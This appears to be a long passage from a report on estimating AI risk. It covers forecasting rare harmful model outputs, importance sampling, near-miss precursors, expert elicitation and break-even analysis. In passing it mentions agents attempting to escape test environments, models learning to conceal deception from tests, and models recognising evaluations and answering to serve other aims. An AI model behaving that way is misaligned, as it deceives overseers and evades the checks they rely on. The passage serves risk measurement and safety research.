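Recording only whether a model passed or failed a test discards information about how likely it was to fail. A query that the model refuses 9,999 times in 10,000 will usually look the same in a test as one that it always refuses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. They then forecast how high the largest of these probabilities would be among many more queries than they tested.

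The method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p). For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in nearly a straight line at high scores. The team fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to rarer queries. With this fit, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor, which is two thirds in this invented example.

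| How rare the query is | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10^−6 | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10^−4 | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10^−2.67, or 0.2% | extrapolated |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10^−1.78, or 1.7% | extrapolated |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10^−1.19, or 6.5% | extrapolated |

A test of 1,000 queries with one response each would almost certainly show no failure, and the rule of three would then give an upper bound of 300 failures in 100,000 uses. Adding up the probabilities along the fitted line gives about a 10% chance of at least one failure in those uses. The second estimate is far more precise, but it depends on the line continuing beyond the data used to fit it.

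Jones and colleagues tested this on queries asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to all the queries. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. When they used 1,000 test queries to forecast the chance of at least one harmful output in up to 500,000 queries, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude.

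The forecast of the worst query was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that share and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, gives 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. A modeller who uses the method should enter the forecast as a wide range.

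Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little computation but misses other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole responses and searched them for a keyword. Their average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1.5.

Estimating the rate of harmful responses by sampling whole responses takes many samples when harmful ones are rare. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling to reduce the number needed. They alter the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version, draw responses from that version, and weight each harmful response by the original model's probability of producing it divided by the unsafe version's. If 200 of 1,000 unsafe responses are harmful and each has a weight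 of 0.0005, the estimate for the original model is 200 × 0.0005 / 1,000, or one in 10,000. The method matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, but it needs access to the model's weights and a reliable way to judge harm. If the unsafe version rarely produces some kind of harmful response that the original does produce, a few very large weights can make the estimate unstable, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes.

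Angell and colleagues also found that testing one response per query can miss most of the queries that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries when they took only its most likely response. When they sampled 10,000 responses per query, it answered 74% of the queries harmfully at least once. Rewording a query had an even larger effect. For one query, they estimated that another model, Phi-4, would respond harmfully with a probability of 5 in a trillion, but one of 25 ordinary paraphrases raised this to 1.5 in a thousand.

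Such sensitivity is a problem for Jones and colleagues' method, whose main assumption is that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. They acknowledge that attackers adapt and users find new applications. They also extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, while a deployed model may receive billions of queries a day.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyses how the forecast goes wrong. Part of the error comes from noise in the highest test scores, which usually makes the forecast slightly too high with the standard fitting method. The rest depends on the system. The forecast is too low if the line bends upward beyond the tested range, and too high if the scores approach a ceiling. It can also be much too low if the test is missing a kind of query. In one of the paper's experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32%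 of prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one.

They then tried the forecast on toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a response began with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the highest probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. These tests used only 44 prompts, fewer than Jones and colleagues ever used. With 5,000 prompts and five other risk scores, including response length and toxicity, the average forecast was too high on four of the five. The method's bias therefore varies, and a modeller cannot correct it with one multiplier.

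A modeller can allow for differences between use and testing by forecasting for more queries. If high-scoring queries might be up to ten times as common in use as in the test, Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis supports forecasting for ten times as many queries. In the example above, the modeller would then use the one-in-a-million row for 100,000 real queries, which raises the forecast from 1.7% to 6.5%. The modeller has to justify the factor of ten separately, because Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of queries can be almost identical on average and still differ by any amount in their worst cases.

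### Near misses and other precursors

A precursor is an event that could have led to harm but stopped short, such as an agent that tries to leave its test environment and fails. Precursors are more common than the harm itself, so their rate is easier to estimate. Other industries investigate near misses routinely, as a former ExxonMobil engineer explains in MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that studies extinction risk from AI). Turning precursors into a rate of harm takes two more numbers:

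rate of harm = precursor rate × probability that a precursor leads to harm / share of harmful events that begin with such a precursor

Suppose agents make 40 escape attempts a year, and one in 50 succeeds and does damage. Escape attempts then lead to 0.8 harmful events a year. If half of all harmful events begin with an escape attempt, the total is 1.6 a year.

Precursors help only if the modeller can estimate the conversion probability from something other than the incident record, for example by testing how often the safeguards stop a staged attempt. If none of the 40 attempts led to harm, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the conversion probability at 3/40, which gives an upper bound of 40 × 3/40 = 3 harmful events a year. The modeller would get the same bound from a year with no harmful events, without knowing about the precursors.

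Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, show that such a test could measure the chance that nobody stops a faulty output before the system carries it out. If harm follows whenever the system carries out a faulty output, this chance equals the conversion probability. It depends on how quickly operators detect a fault and whether they can override the system. A modeller who counts precursors under close supervision therefore needs a different conversion probability for a product that acts without approval.

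In 2012, faulty trading software lost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes. In their case study, Srivastava and Sah set this loss equal to probability of failure × 0.9 × $500 million and conclude that each software deployment had about a 98% chance of failure. But $440 million is the loss from one failure, not the average over all deployments, and a case chosen because it failed can't be used to estimate how often such deployments fail. If the firm had made 1,000 similar deployments and one failed, the probability would be 0.1% and the expected loss about $450,000 per deployment.

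The conversion probability can also change without anyone noticing. The MIRI essay distinguishes evident failures, which operators see in normal work, from hidden ones, such as an emergency valve that has stuck open. A broken monitoring system is a hidden failure that makes each precursor more dangerous and may also reduce the number that operators record. The essay adds that training an AI system to pass tests for deception may teach it to conceal deception, in which case the data would show fewer precursors while the danger grew.

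Minor events may not predict severe ones even when all the data are available. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) fits a curve to the severity of errors by 21 open-weight language models and uses it to predict the number of severe errors. Only four predictions came within a factor of 1.5, and none was too high. A modeller who extrapolates from small losses may well underestimate large ones.

For some behaviours, a developer can produce the precursors artificially. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) defines a series of increasingly severe events, each of which includes the next. It estimates how often the mildest event occurs, then how often cases at each level reach the next, and multiplies these probabilities. With three levels at 10% each, the most severe event has a probability of one in 1,000. The paper estimates the probability of extremely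 long responses from as few as 200 evaluations, and notes that direct measurement, including OpenAI's simulation of deployment, loses precision when a behaviour is this rare. Its prompts come from an artificial distribution, so the results are useful for comparing models but are not base rates for real use.

### When incidents arrive together

The Poisson model assumes incidents are independent, but AI incidents often won't be, because thousands of firms may run the same model and one person can copy an agent any number of times. A single flaw can then cause many incidents in one month, followed by a long quiet period. The average may stay the same, but the counts vary more than a Poisson model predicts, which statisticians call overdispersion.

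The negative binomial distribution is the usual alternative. It lets the underlying rate itself vary from year to year. For an average of μ incidents a year,

Poisson variance = μ

negative binomial variance = μ + μ²/k

A smaller k means more clustering. With an average of 10 incidents a year and k = 2, the variance is 60 instead of 10.

| | Poisson | Negative binomial, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average per year | 10 | 10 |
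| Range that covers about 95% of years | 4 to 17 | 0 to 30 |
| Chance of 20 or more incidents | 0.3% | 11% |
| Chance of no incidents | 0.005% | 2.8% |

If every incident costs the same, the expected loss is identical in both columns, so a cost-benefit model that uses only the average gives the same result for both. The choice between them matters a lot to an insurer, because a year with 20 claims should come about once in 290 years under the Poisson model but about once in nine years under the negative binomial.

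Choosing k is difficult. With a long record, the modeller can estimate it as μ² / (variance − μ), but a few years of AI incidents will not give a reliable variance. The modeller may find it easier to forecast the number of flaws or campaigns and, separately, the number of victims of each, since engineers can at least estimate how many customers share a model. Otherwise the modeller should try several values of k.

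Clustering also weakens the evidence from a year without incidents. Under the Poisson model, such a year gives a 95% upper bound of 3.0 on the average number of incidents per year. The bound rises to 6.9 with k = 2 and to 19 with k = 1, because clustering makes a system with a high average more likely to go a whole year without an incident.

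## Estimating parameters by expert judgement

The formulas for rare events require inputs that no record supplies, such as a prior for the rate or the chance that a precursor leads to harm. Modellers usually ask experts to estimate them. Jackson and colleagues think this is partly a substitute for better tests, since current benchmarks rarely measure the quantities that risk models use. The estimates depend a good deal on how the modeller asks the questions and handles disagreement among the experts.

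### The IDEA protocol

SaferAI used the IDEA protocol, which stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. It is a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and learn between rounds what the others said. Each expert first studies the scenario alone, together with base rates, incident reports and a description of the benchmark tasks. For every parameter, the expert then answers four questions:

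1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies in your range?

The questions come in this order to reduce overconfidence. People who start from a best guess tend to set their limits too close to it.

The organisers then show the group the median answers and focus the discussion on the parameters they disagree about most. Afterwards each expert gives a second estimate, which goes into the model. The experts don't have to agree or change their answers. Discussion can still spread one confident person's mistake, so a modeller should keep the first-round answers, which show how much independent support an estimate had.

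The workload is heavy. SaferAI aims for about five levels of AI capability per parameter, each defined by the hardest benchmark task that the AI solves more than 90% of the time. If each expert gives four numbers per parameter at each level, a scenario with ten parameters would require 200 numbers from each expert in each round. Murray and colleagues report that one scenario can take up to a month of part-time work.

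To save effort, they don't estimate uplift for steps that already succeed more than 85% of the time without AI. For one step this hardly matters, because going from 85% to 100% multiplies the attack's chance of success by only about 1.18. But with four such steps, the omitted uplift could be as much as 1.18^4, or about 1.9, and leaving it out can only make AI look less dangerous.

All the experts also read the same briefing. If it understates how often attacks happen, they all start from the same low figure and probably won't notice the problem in discussion. The shared error then compounds across parameters.

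### From answers to distributions

The modeller next fits a curve to each expert's answers. For probabilities, SaferAI uses the beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1 and can be skewed in either direction. For quantities such as damage, it uses the PERT distribution, whose mean is the weighted average of the lowest, most likely and highest values given earlier. The lowest and highest values in that formula are the ends of the fitted curve rather than of the expert's stated range. An expert who gives a range of $50,000 to $1 million with 80% confidence leaves a 20% chance that the true value lies outside it, so the curve has to extend further.

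The fit assumes that experts' stated confidence is accurate. If their 80% ranges contain the true value only half the time, and their errors are roughly normal, the ranges should be about 1.9 times as wide.

How the experts' estimates are combined can matter more than the shape of the curve. Suppose five experts estimate that a criminal group makes 10, 12, 15, 20 and 200 attempts a year. The median is 15 and the mean is 51. SaferAI shows the group the median during the discussion, but its simulation picks an expert at random with equal probability for each run, so the expected number of attempts is the mean. The highest estimate therefore more than triples the expected loss compared with using the median. Using the median would discard useful knowledge if that expert knows about automated attacks the others have overlooked, but the mean is far too high if the expert misread the question.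 The modeller has to read the experts' written reasons to find out which is the case.

In each run, the simulation takes all the parameters from the same expert. Suppose one expert gives each of two attack steps a 20% chance and another gives each step 80%. Their overall estimates are 4% and 64%, which average 34%. If the modeller averages each step first, the result is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, which relies on a 50% chance per step that neither expert gave.

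Asking the experts directly for the total yearly damage is also useful. If they agree on every step but reject the model's total, they disagree with the model's structure, which the modeller chose and their estimates did not cover.

### Cooke's method

Equal weighting gives careless experts as much influence as careful ones. The best-known alternative, the mathematician Roger Cooke's "classical model", weights experts by how well they answer "seed questions" from their own field, to which the modeller knows the answers but the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. If an expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and the 50th, 45% between the 50th and the 95th, and 5% above the 95th.

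The method measures how far an expert departs from this pattern:

D = 2N × sum of s × ln(s / p)

Here N is the number of seed questions, p is the expected share of answers in each of the four intervals and s is the observed share. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance, which comes from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. An information score rewards narrow ranges, and the two are multiplied:

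weight = calibration score × information score

Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight. The table shows two invented experts who each answered ten seed questions.

| | Below range | Lower half | Upper half | Above range | D | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

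Expert B's ranges missed the true value six times in ten. Even if B's ranges were narrow enough to give B twice A's information score, B would get less than 1% of the total weight.

Ten questions give a noisy score, though. If the answer above A's range had fallen below it instead, A's calibration score would have dropped from 0.83 to 0.30. The seed questions also have to resemble the real ones, which is hard for AI risk. They could come from recent attack counts, unpublished benchmark results or uplift trials. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts forecast the results of one such trial. SaferAI gives its experts calibration exercises as training but doesn't use the results to weight their estimates.

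### Three false estimates and one reviewer

SaferAI tested whether expert review catches wrong numbers by sending one cybersecurity expert the ransomware scenario with twelve probabilities to review. It had falsified three of the probabilities and the reasoning behind them.

| Attack step | Original best guess | False best guess | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high; suggested 60% |
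| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting the data | 90% | 25% | Not a significant obstacle for the attacker |

The reviewer objected to all three, and each time his view was closer to the original estimate. Murray and colleagues conclude that the review process works as planned, at least for cyber risks.

Three catches out of three are weak evidence of that. A reviewer who missed 63% of such errors would still catch three in a row 5% of the time. SaferAI had also told him that the scenario might contain false values, so he was probably more suspicious than an ordinary reviewer. The paper doesn't report how he responded to the nine genuine estimates. If he objected to all twelve, his catches would not show that he could tell false estimates from genuine ones. If he objected to only the three false ones, the result is impressive, since picking three out of twelve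 at random would find them once in 220 tries.

The false values were also 20 to 65 percentage points away from the originals. An error of 10% in each of twelve steps, enough to triple the final probability, would be much harder to notice. This kind of test also can't show that the original estimates were right, because the reviewer may share the modellers' assumptions. In its notes, SaferAI describes the source material for all three steps as weak. A more informative test would use several reviewers who haven't been warned, include smaller errors in both directions, and count objections to genuine values.

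### Language models as estimators

Because experts are scarce and slow, SaferAI also had a language model play five cybersecurity experts, each with a background and a working style, and averaged their answers. SaferAI's tests gave this method limited support. The simulated experts estimated higher uplift for harder benchmark tasks, and their estimates changed sensibly when SaferAI made the attacker stronger or the defences better. Uplift estimates for the same AI systems differed by at most 3.6 percentage points between two benchmarks.

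These tests measure consistency, and an estimator can be consistently wrong. The simulated experts agreed closely with one of two human groups, but the human groups evidently differed, so the result doesn't establish which estimates were accurate. Other research that Jackson and colleagues review is similarly mixed. Selby and colleagues found that language models can produce informative priors, but that different models disagree and are biased towards contexts well represented in their training data.

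Simulated experts are also less independent than they look, because changing the persona changes the wording and emphasis of the answers but not the underlying model. If the errors of any two simulated experts have a correlation of 0.8 (an invented figure), five of them provide about as much information as 1.2 independent experts, and fifty provide only slightly more.

The instructions can also bias the estimates. In its published prompt, SaferAI tells the model that it has been overconfident in the past, and reminds it that errors by AI tools slow attackers down and make failure more likely. The simulated experts may have been right that current AI hinders some skilled attackers, but SaferAI had already suggested that argument in the prompt. A modeller could test the reminder's effect by running the estimates again without it.

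A deeper objection is that the method is circular, because it uses an AI system to estimate how dangerous AI systems are. Jackson and colleagues warn that more capable models may recognise what an evaluation is for and give answers that serve some other aim. Even without such an aim, a model that misunderstands its own abilities will give estimates that reflect the misunderstanding. SaferAI's simulated experts were much more doubtful than the human experts that an AI system which had mastered Cybench would be useful to attackers. They had an ordinary reason for doubt, since Cybench contains only hacking-competition tasks, but a biased estimator would also do the most damage by understating the risk.

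The objection is weaker for parameters that have little to do with AI, such as the number of ransomware groups before 2023, and the modeller can often check those estimates. For uplift, language models are better used to draft estimates and find counterarguments than to replace the human panel. Whether they will soon forecast as well as the best people is disputed. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) accuses the Forecasting Research Institute of leaving important nuance out of its summary of superforecasters' views on this question. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer.

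### The record of experts on AI

Much of the evidence on expert forecasts of AI comes from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and skilled forecasters. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, over nine months, both experts and superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact. Well-calibrated forecasters also revise their forecasts, but they shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the next revision. If a panel keeps revising upwards, a modeller has reason to suspect that its current figure is also too low, though one revision doesn't establish such a pattern.

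FRI's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* shows how misjudging AI progress can distort a risk estimate. FRI asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimated 0.3% as a baseline and 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

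Both groups expected the AI capabilities in the study to arrive in 2030 at the earliest. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, a summary of the study, reports that AI systems had already reached some of them. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on the troubleshooting test, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties.

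Suppose a modeller had given the capability a 10% chance of existing by 2028. The combined estimate would be 0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × 0.3% = 0.42% a year. Once the capability exists, the same experts' estimate is 1.5%, which is 3.6 times as high, even though their views on the biology haven't changed. A modeller should therefore ask for the risk at each level of capability and use test results to update the capability level, instead of asking for one figure that includes a guess about timing.

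The conditional figures can't be checked against past cases, because no such epidemic has occurred. They also depend on what else happens. For example, the experts expected that screening synthetic DNA orders, together with safeguards on AI models, would bring the risk back close to the baseline.

### Whether specialists overrate the dangers they study

Conversely, people who choose to study a danger may tend to exaggerate it. The main evidence comes from FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, in which experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Few people changed their minds, even though the organisers paid participants for persuading others.

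In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer selection as one explanation. People become AI researchers partly because they believe AI can change the world, and their colleagues reinforce that belief. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect a similar effect among forecasters, since many belong to communities that already worry about existential risk.

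Selection is a plausible source of bias, but the gap between the groups doesn't show which of them is wrong. The experts may know something that the superforecasters don't. In the biological study, both the generalists and the specialists underestimated AI progress, so general forecasting skill doesn't guarantee accurate estimates here.

Experts can also underestimate how fast AI improves and overestimate the harm it does once it has improved. Suppose they give a dangerous capability a 20% chance when the true chance is 60%, and put the yearly risk given that capability at 1.5% when it is really 0.5%. Both pairs multiply to 0.3%, so the errors happen to cancel, and correcting only one can make the overall estimate worse. Once the capability arrives, only the second error remains, and the estimate is three times too high.

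### The case against using these probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor think that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable for governments to use. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past cases or to a trusted model of how the world works. Insurers use past cases for car accidents, and astronomers use both for asteroid impacts. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters of AI extinction have neither, so they must rely on personal judgement. In the 2022 tournament, the upper-quartile estimate among AI experts was at least 100 times the lower-quartile estimate among superforecasters.

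Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record gives little reason to trust a forecaster's estimates of rare events, because scoring rules hardly penalise overestimating them. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, showing that the other is better takes on the order of a hundred million questions with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score.

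The error is easier to detect than this suggests. If both forecasters answer the same questions, most of the noise cancels and roughly 100,000 questions are enough. If the questions cover only events with true probabilities below 1%, about 1,000 are enough, because the cautious forecaster expects ten events and about five occur. A forecaster who gives 1% to 300 independent events that are really one-in-a-million will almost certainly see none of them happen, an outcome that would be only 5% likely if 1% were right. A track record can therefore expose large overestimates if it includes enough forecasts of rare events. The harder problem, which Narayanan and Kapoor also raise, is that skill at forecasting rare events in other fields may not carry over to AI.

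Their conclusion also rests on the view that a state which restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that a number nobody can justify doesn't provide one. They don't object to companies and other private decision makers using such forecasts, so an insurer or a developer could accept most of the essay and still build a risk model. They also support forecasts of AI milestones, which people can score within a few years. The forecasts of when AI would reach the capabilities in the biological study were of this kind, and test results showed that some of the predicted dates were too late.

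The standard reply is that a decision made without stated numbers still assumes some. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and would prevent half the harm from an incident that costs $10 billion. It breaks even at

break-even probability = cost / (harm × share prevented) = $10 million / $5 billion = 0.2% a year

Someone who rejects the safeguard based only on expected loss is acting as if the probability were below 0.2%, even if they never write that down. One reader made a related point in a comment on the essay, that if the risk is so uncertain, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary either. The essay deliberately omits reasons why forecasts might be too low, on the grounds that those who want restrictions have to prove their case.

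The reply is correct about the logic of decisions. It doesn't improve the estimates, but it gives a way to tell when their poor quality matters. If experts' estimates run from 0.02% to 2%, they fall on both sides of the 0.2% break-even point and can't settle whether to buy this safeguard. If the safeguard cost only $500,000, it would break even at 0.01%, and every expert's estimate would support buying it. A bias that all the experts share could still put the whole range on the wrong side of the break-even point. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend policies that make sense across a range of possible risks, and finding such policies requires at least a rough idea of where the break-even points are.

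### Events that nobody has listed

Even a break-even calculation assumes that the modeller knows which incident to consider. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can list all the relevant events for frontier AI. Experts can only estimate probabilities for outcomes that someone has defined, and some of the worst outcomes may not have occurred to any expert. The paper also warns against the "Lucretius problem", the habit of treating the worst event so far as the worst that can happen.

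Carpenter and colleagues divide events into those that have occurred, those that someone has imagined and those that nobody has imagined yet, and propose a routine for moving events out of the last group. An agency writes a detailed story of an AI catastrophe, and a separate community of insurance underwriters estimates its probability and losses. The agency then publishes the story with an updated risk estimate, and the cycle repeats. Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and underwriters to stay independent, which seems wise because people who have just invented a vivid disaster may find it too believable.

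Their template is an exercise that the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program sets for insurers. In one version, insurers estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a given day. The precise details make the loss much easier to estimate, because insurers can look up which clients have property in the area.

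But they make the probability harder to estimate, and the Atlanta exercise doesn't include that step. The chance of that exact bomb on that corner at that hour is practically zero. To get a useful rate, the underwriters have to decide what the story represents, such as any radioactive bomb in Atlanta or any in a large American city. That choice could easily change the answer by a factor of ten or more. It also affects whether two stories overlap. If they do, adding their losses would count some of the harm twice.

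If the stories don't overlap and the estimates are sound, the total is a lower bound on the risk, because it leaves out events that nobody has imagined. The modeller can get some idea of how much is missing from how the total grows. If three rounds of stories add $30 million, $28 million and $27 million of expected yearly loss, the list is far from complete. If they add $30 million, $10 million and $3 million, the list may be nearly complete, or the writers may have run out of ideas. Stories from a new group of writers with a different background would help show which is the case.

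## How a wrong input changes a safety decision

A developer uses a cost-benefit model to decide whether to buy a safeguard, and the model's numbers come from databases, statistical bounds and expert panels. A small error in those numbers can reverse the decision, though even a very large one may not change it.

### The break-even point

At the break-even probability, a safeguard's expected yearly benefit (probability of an incident × share of risk removed × loss) equals its yearly cost, so

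break-even probability = cost / (share of risk removed × loss)

In a hypothetical case, a safeguard costs $40 million a year and halves the chance of an incident that would cost $10 billion. The safeguard breaks even if the annual probability of the incident without it is $40 million / (0.5 × $10 billion), or 0.8%.

A developer who believes the probability is 0.4% expects a benefit of $20 million a year and rejects the safeguard, which costs $40 million a year. If the true probability is 2%, the benefit would have been $100 million, so the developer forgoes a net $60 million a year in expectation. If the developer instead believes the probability is 2% when it is actually 0.04%, they buy the safeguard for a benefit of only $2 million a year and waste $38 million a year.

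| Believed probability | True probability | Decision | Yearly cost of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 2% | wrongly rejects | $60 million |
| 2% | 0.04% | wrongly buys | $38 million |
| 0.02% | 0.6% | rightly rejects | none |
| 0.7% | 0.9% | wrongly rejects | $5 million |

The developer in the third row is wrong by a factor of 30 but loses nothing, because the believed and true probabilities are both below 0.8%. In the last row, an error of less than a third reverses the decision, but it costs little because the true probability is close to break-even. A wrong decision costs $5 billion times the distance between the true probability and 0.8%. An unnecessary safeguard never wastes more than its price, because the true probability can be at most 0.8 percentage points below the threshold. Skipping a needed safeguard can lose much more, because the true probability can be much further above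 the threshold.

Errors in the other inputs change the break-even point. If the safeguard removes only 20% of the risk, the break-even point rises to 2%. If the developer counts only the $2 billion it would have to pay and ignores the harm to everyone else, the break-even point rises to 4%.

A developer with more than two options has more than one break-even point. Suppose the developer can also buy a basic version of the safeguard that costs $10 million and removes 30% of the risk. The basic version breaks even at a probability of 0.33%. Upgrading to the full version costs another $30 million and removes another 20% of the original risk, so the upgrade breaks even at 1.5%. At a probability of 1%, the full version would gain $10 million, but the basic version would gain $20 million. The cheaper option also makes mistakes less costly. A developer who believes the probability is 0.4% when it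 is 2% now buys the basic version and forgoes $10 million a year, instead of buying nothing and forgoing $60 million.

### What it is worth to find out

The developer may have two candidate figures for the yearly probability rather than one. For example, it might give a 75% chance to 0.4% and a 25% chance to 2%, for an average of 0.75 × 0.4% + 0.25 × 2% = 0.8%. Buying the full safeguard would gain $60 million a year if the probability is 2% and lose $20 million a year if it is 0.4%. Weighted by their chances, these average to zero, the same as not buying.

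If a study revealed the right figure beforehand, the developer would buy only in the 2% case, for an expected gain of 0.25 × $60 million, or $15 million a year. This is the value of perfect information, the most any study can be worth for this decision. A study that is right 80% of the time would lead the developer to buy correctly with a probability of 20% and mistakenly with a probability of 15%, so it is worth 0.20 × $60 million − 0.15 × $20 million, or $9 million a year.

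A study doesn't help the person deciding if none of its possible results would change the decision. For example, if the two candidate values were 0.1% and 0.3%, the developer would reject the safeguard either way.

The calculation relies on the developer's beliefs, which may themselves be wrong. An overconfident developer that gives the 2% figure only a 5% chance will value perfect information at $3 million a year. It will turn down a $10 million study that a developer with the 75/25 belief would pay for, so it is less likely to discover its mistake.

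### How small errors multiply

The developer probably calculated its 0.4% by multiplying several parameters, such as the number of attackers, their attempts per year and the chance of success at each step. Suppose there are five parameters, each too low by a factor of 1.5. No single error would look alarming to a reviewer, but together they make the result too low by a factor of 1.5^5, or about 7.6. A true probability of 2% then comes out as 0.26%, and the developer rejects the safeguard.

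If the errors have the same typical size but independent directions, their logarithms add up like independent noise, and the typical total grows with the square root of the number of parameters:

shared direction: 1.5^5 ≈ 7.6

independent directions: 1.5^√5 ≈ 2.5

If the errors were independent, the 2% would typically come out near 0.8% or near 5%. In most real cases the errors are probably partly correlated, because the same analysts read the same sources. If every pair of log errors has a correlation of 0.5, the typical combined error is a factor of about 4.8.

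Deliberate caution can bias all the parameters in the same direction. A cautious analyst may enter the 90th percentile of each of the five parameters and describe the result as a 90th-percentile estimate. If the parameters are independent, lognormal and equally uncertain, their product is actually at about the 99.8th percentile. It is better to enter the whole distribution for each parameter and apply the caution once, to the result.

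More simulation runs do not correct wrong inputs. Suppose the true expected benefit is $100 million a year, but the five low inputs imply $13 million, and the results of single runs have a standard deviation of $40 million. The standard error of the average is $0.4 million after 10,000 runs and $0.04 million after a million, but both averages are still about $87 million too low. Touzet and colleagues list "garbage in, garbage out" among the drawbacks of Monte Carlo simulation.

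### Mean and median

Even an unbiased distribution leads to a wrong decision if the modeller takes the wrong summary from it. For uncertain rates and losses, modellers often use a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a normal curve with standard deviation σ. Its mean is higher than its median:

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

Suppose an expert's estimate follows a lognormal distribution, with a 90% interval from a tenth of the median to ten times the median. On the log scale, each end is 1.645 standard deviations from the median, so σ = ln 10 / 1.645 = 1.40. The mean is then e^(σ²/2) = e^0.98 times the median, or about 2.7 times.

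If the median is 0.4% a year, the mean is about 1.07%, and the safeguard is worth $53 million a year. The developer should therefore buy it, even though there is a 69% chance that the true figure is below break-even. The gains if the figure is high more than make up for the likely loss, and the highest 5% of values account for about 40% of the mean.

The width of the interval therefore matters as much as its midpoint. If the expert's range had run from a third of the median to three times the median, the mean would be only 1.25 times the median, or 0.5%, and the developer would reject the safeguard. If it had run from a thirtieth of the median to thirty times the median, the mean would be 8.5 times the median. Overconfident experts give ranges that are too narrow, which lowers the mean, as the language models' narrow ranges did in SaferAI's cyber report.

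### The argument over 'Dissolving' AI Risk

A long public argument about which summary to use followed *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay that the health economist Froolow entered in a contest run by the philanthropic Future Fund. The essay estimates the chance that an AI system escapes control and permanently disempowers humanity. It uses a model by Joe Carlsmith in which six steps must all happen, and takes the probabilities from a survey of 42 people, mostly readers of forums where AI risk is a common topic.

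Froolow had a computer pick one person's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiply the answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. The results are lopsided because low answers affect the product more than high ones. Six answers of 60% multiply to 4.7%. Changing one to 10% lowers the product to 0.8%, while changing one to 100% raises it only to 7.8%. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher.

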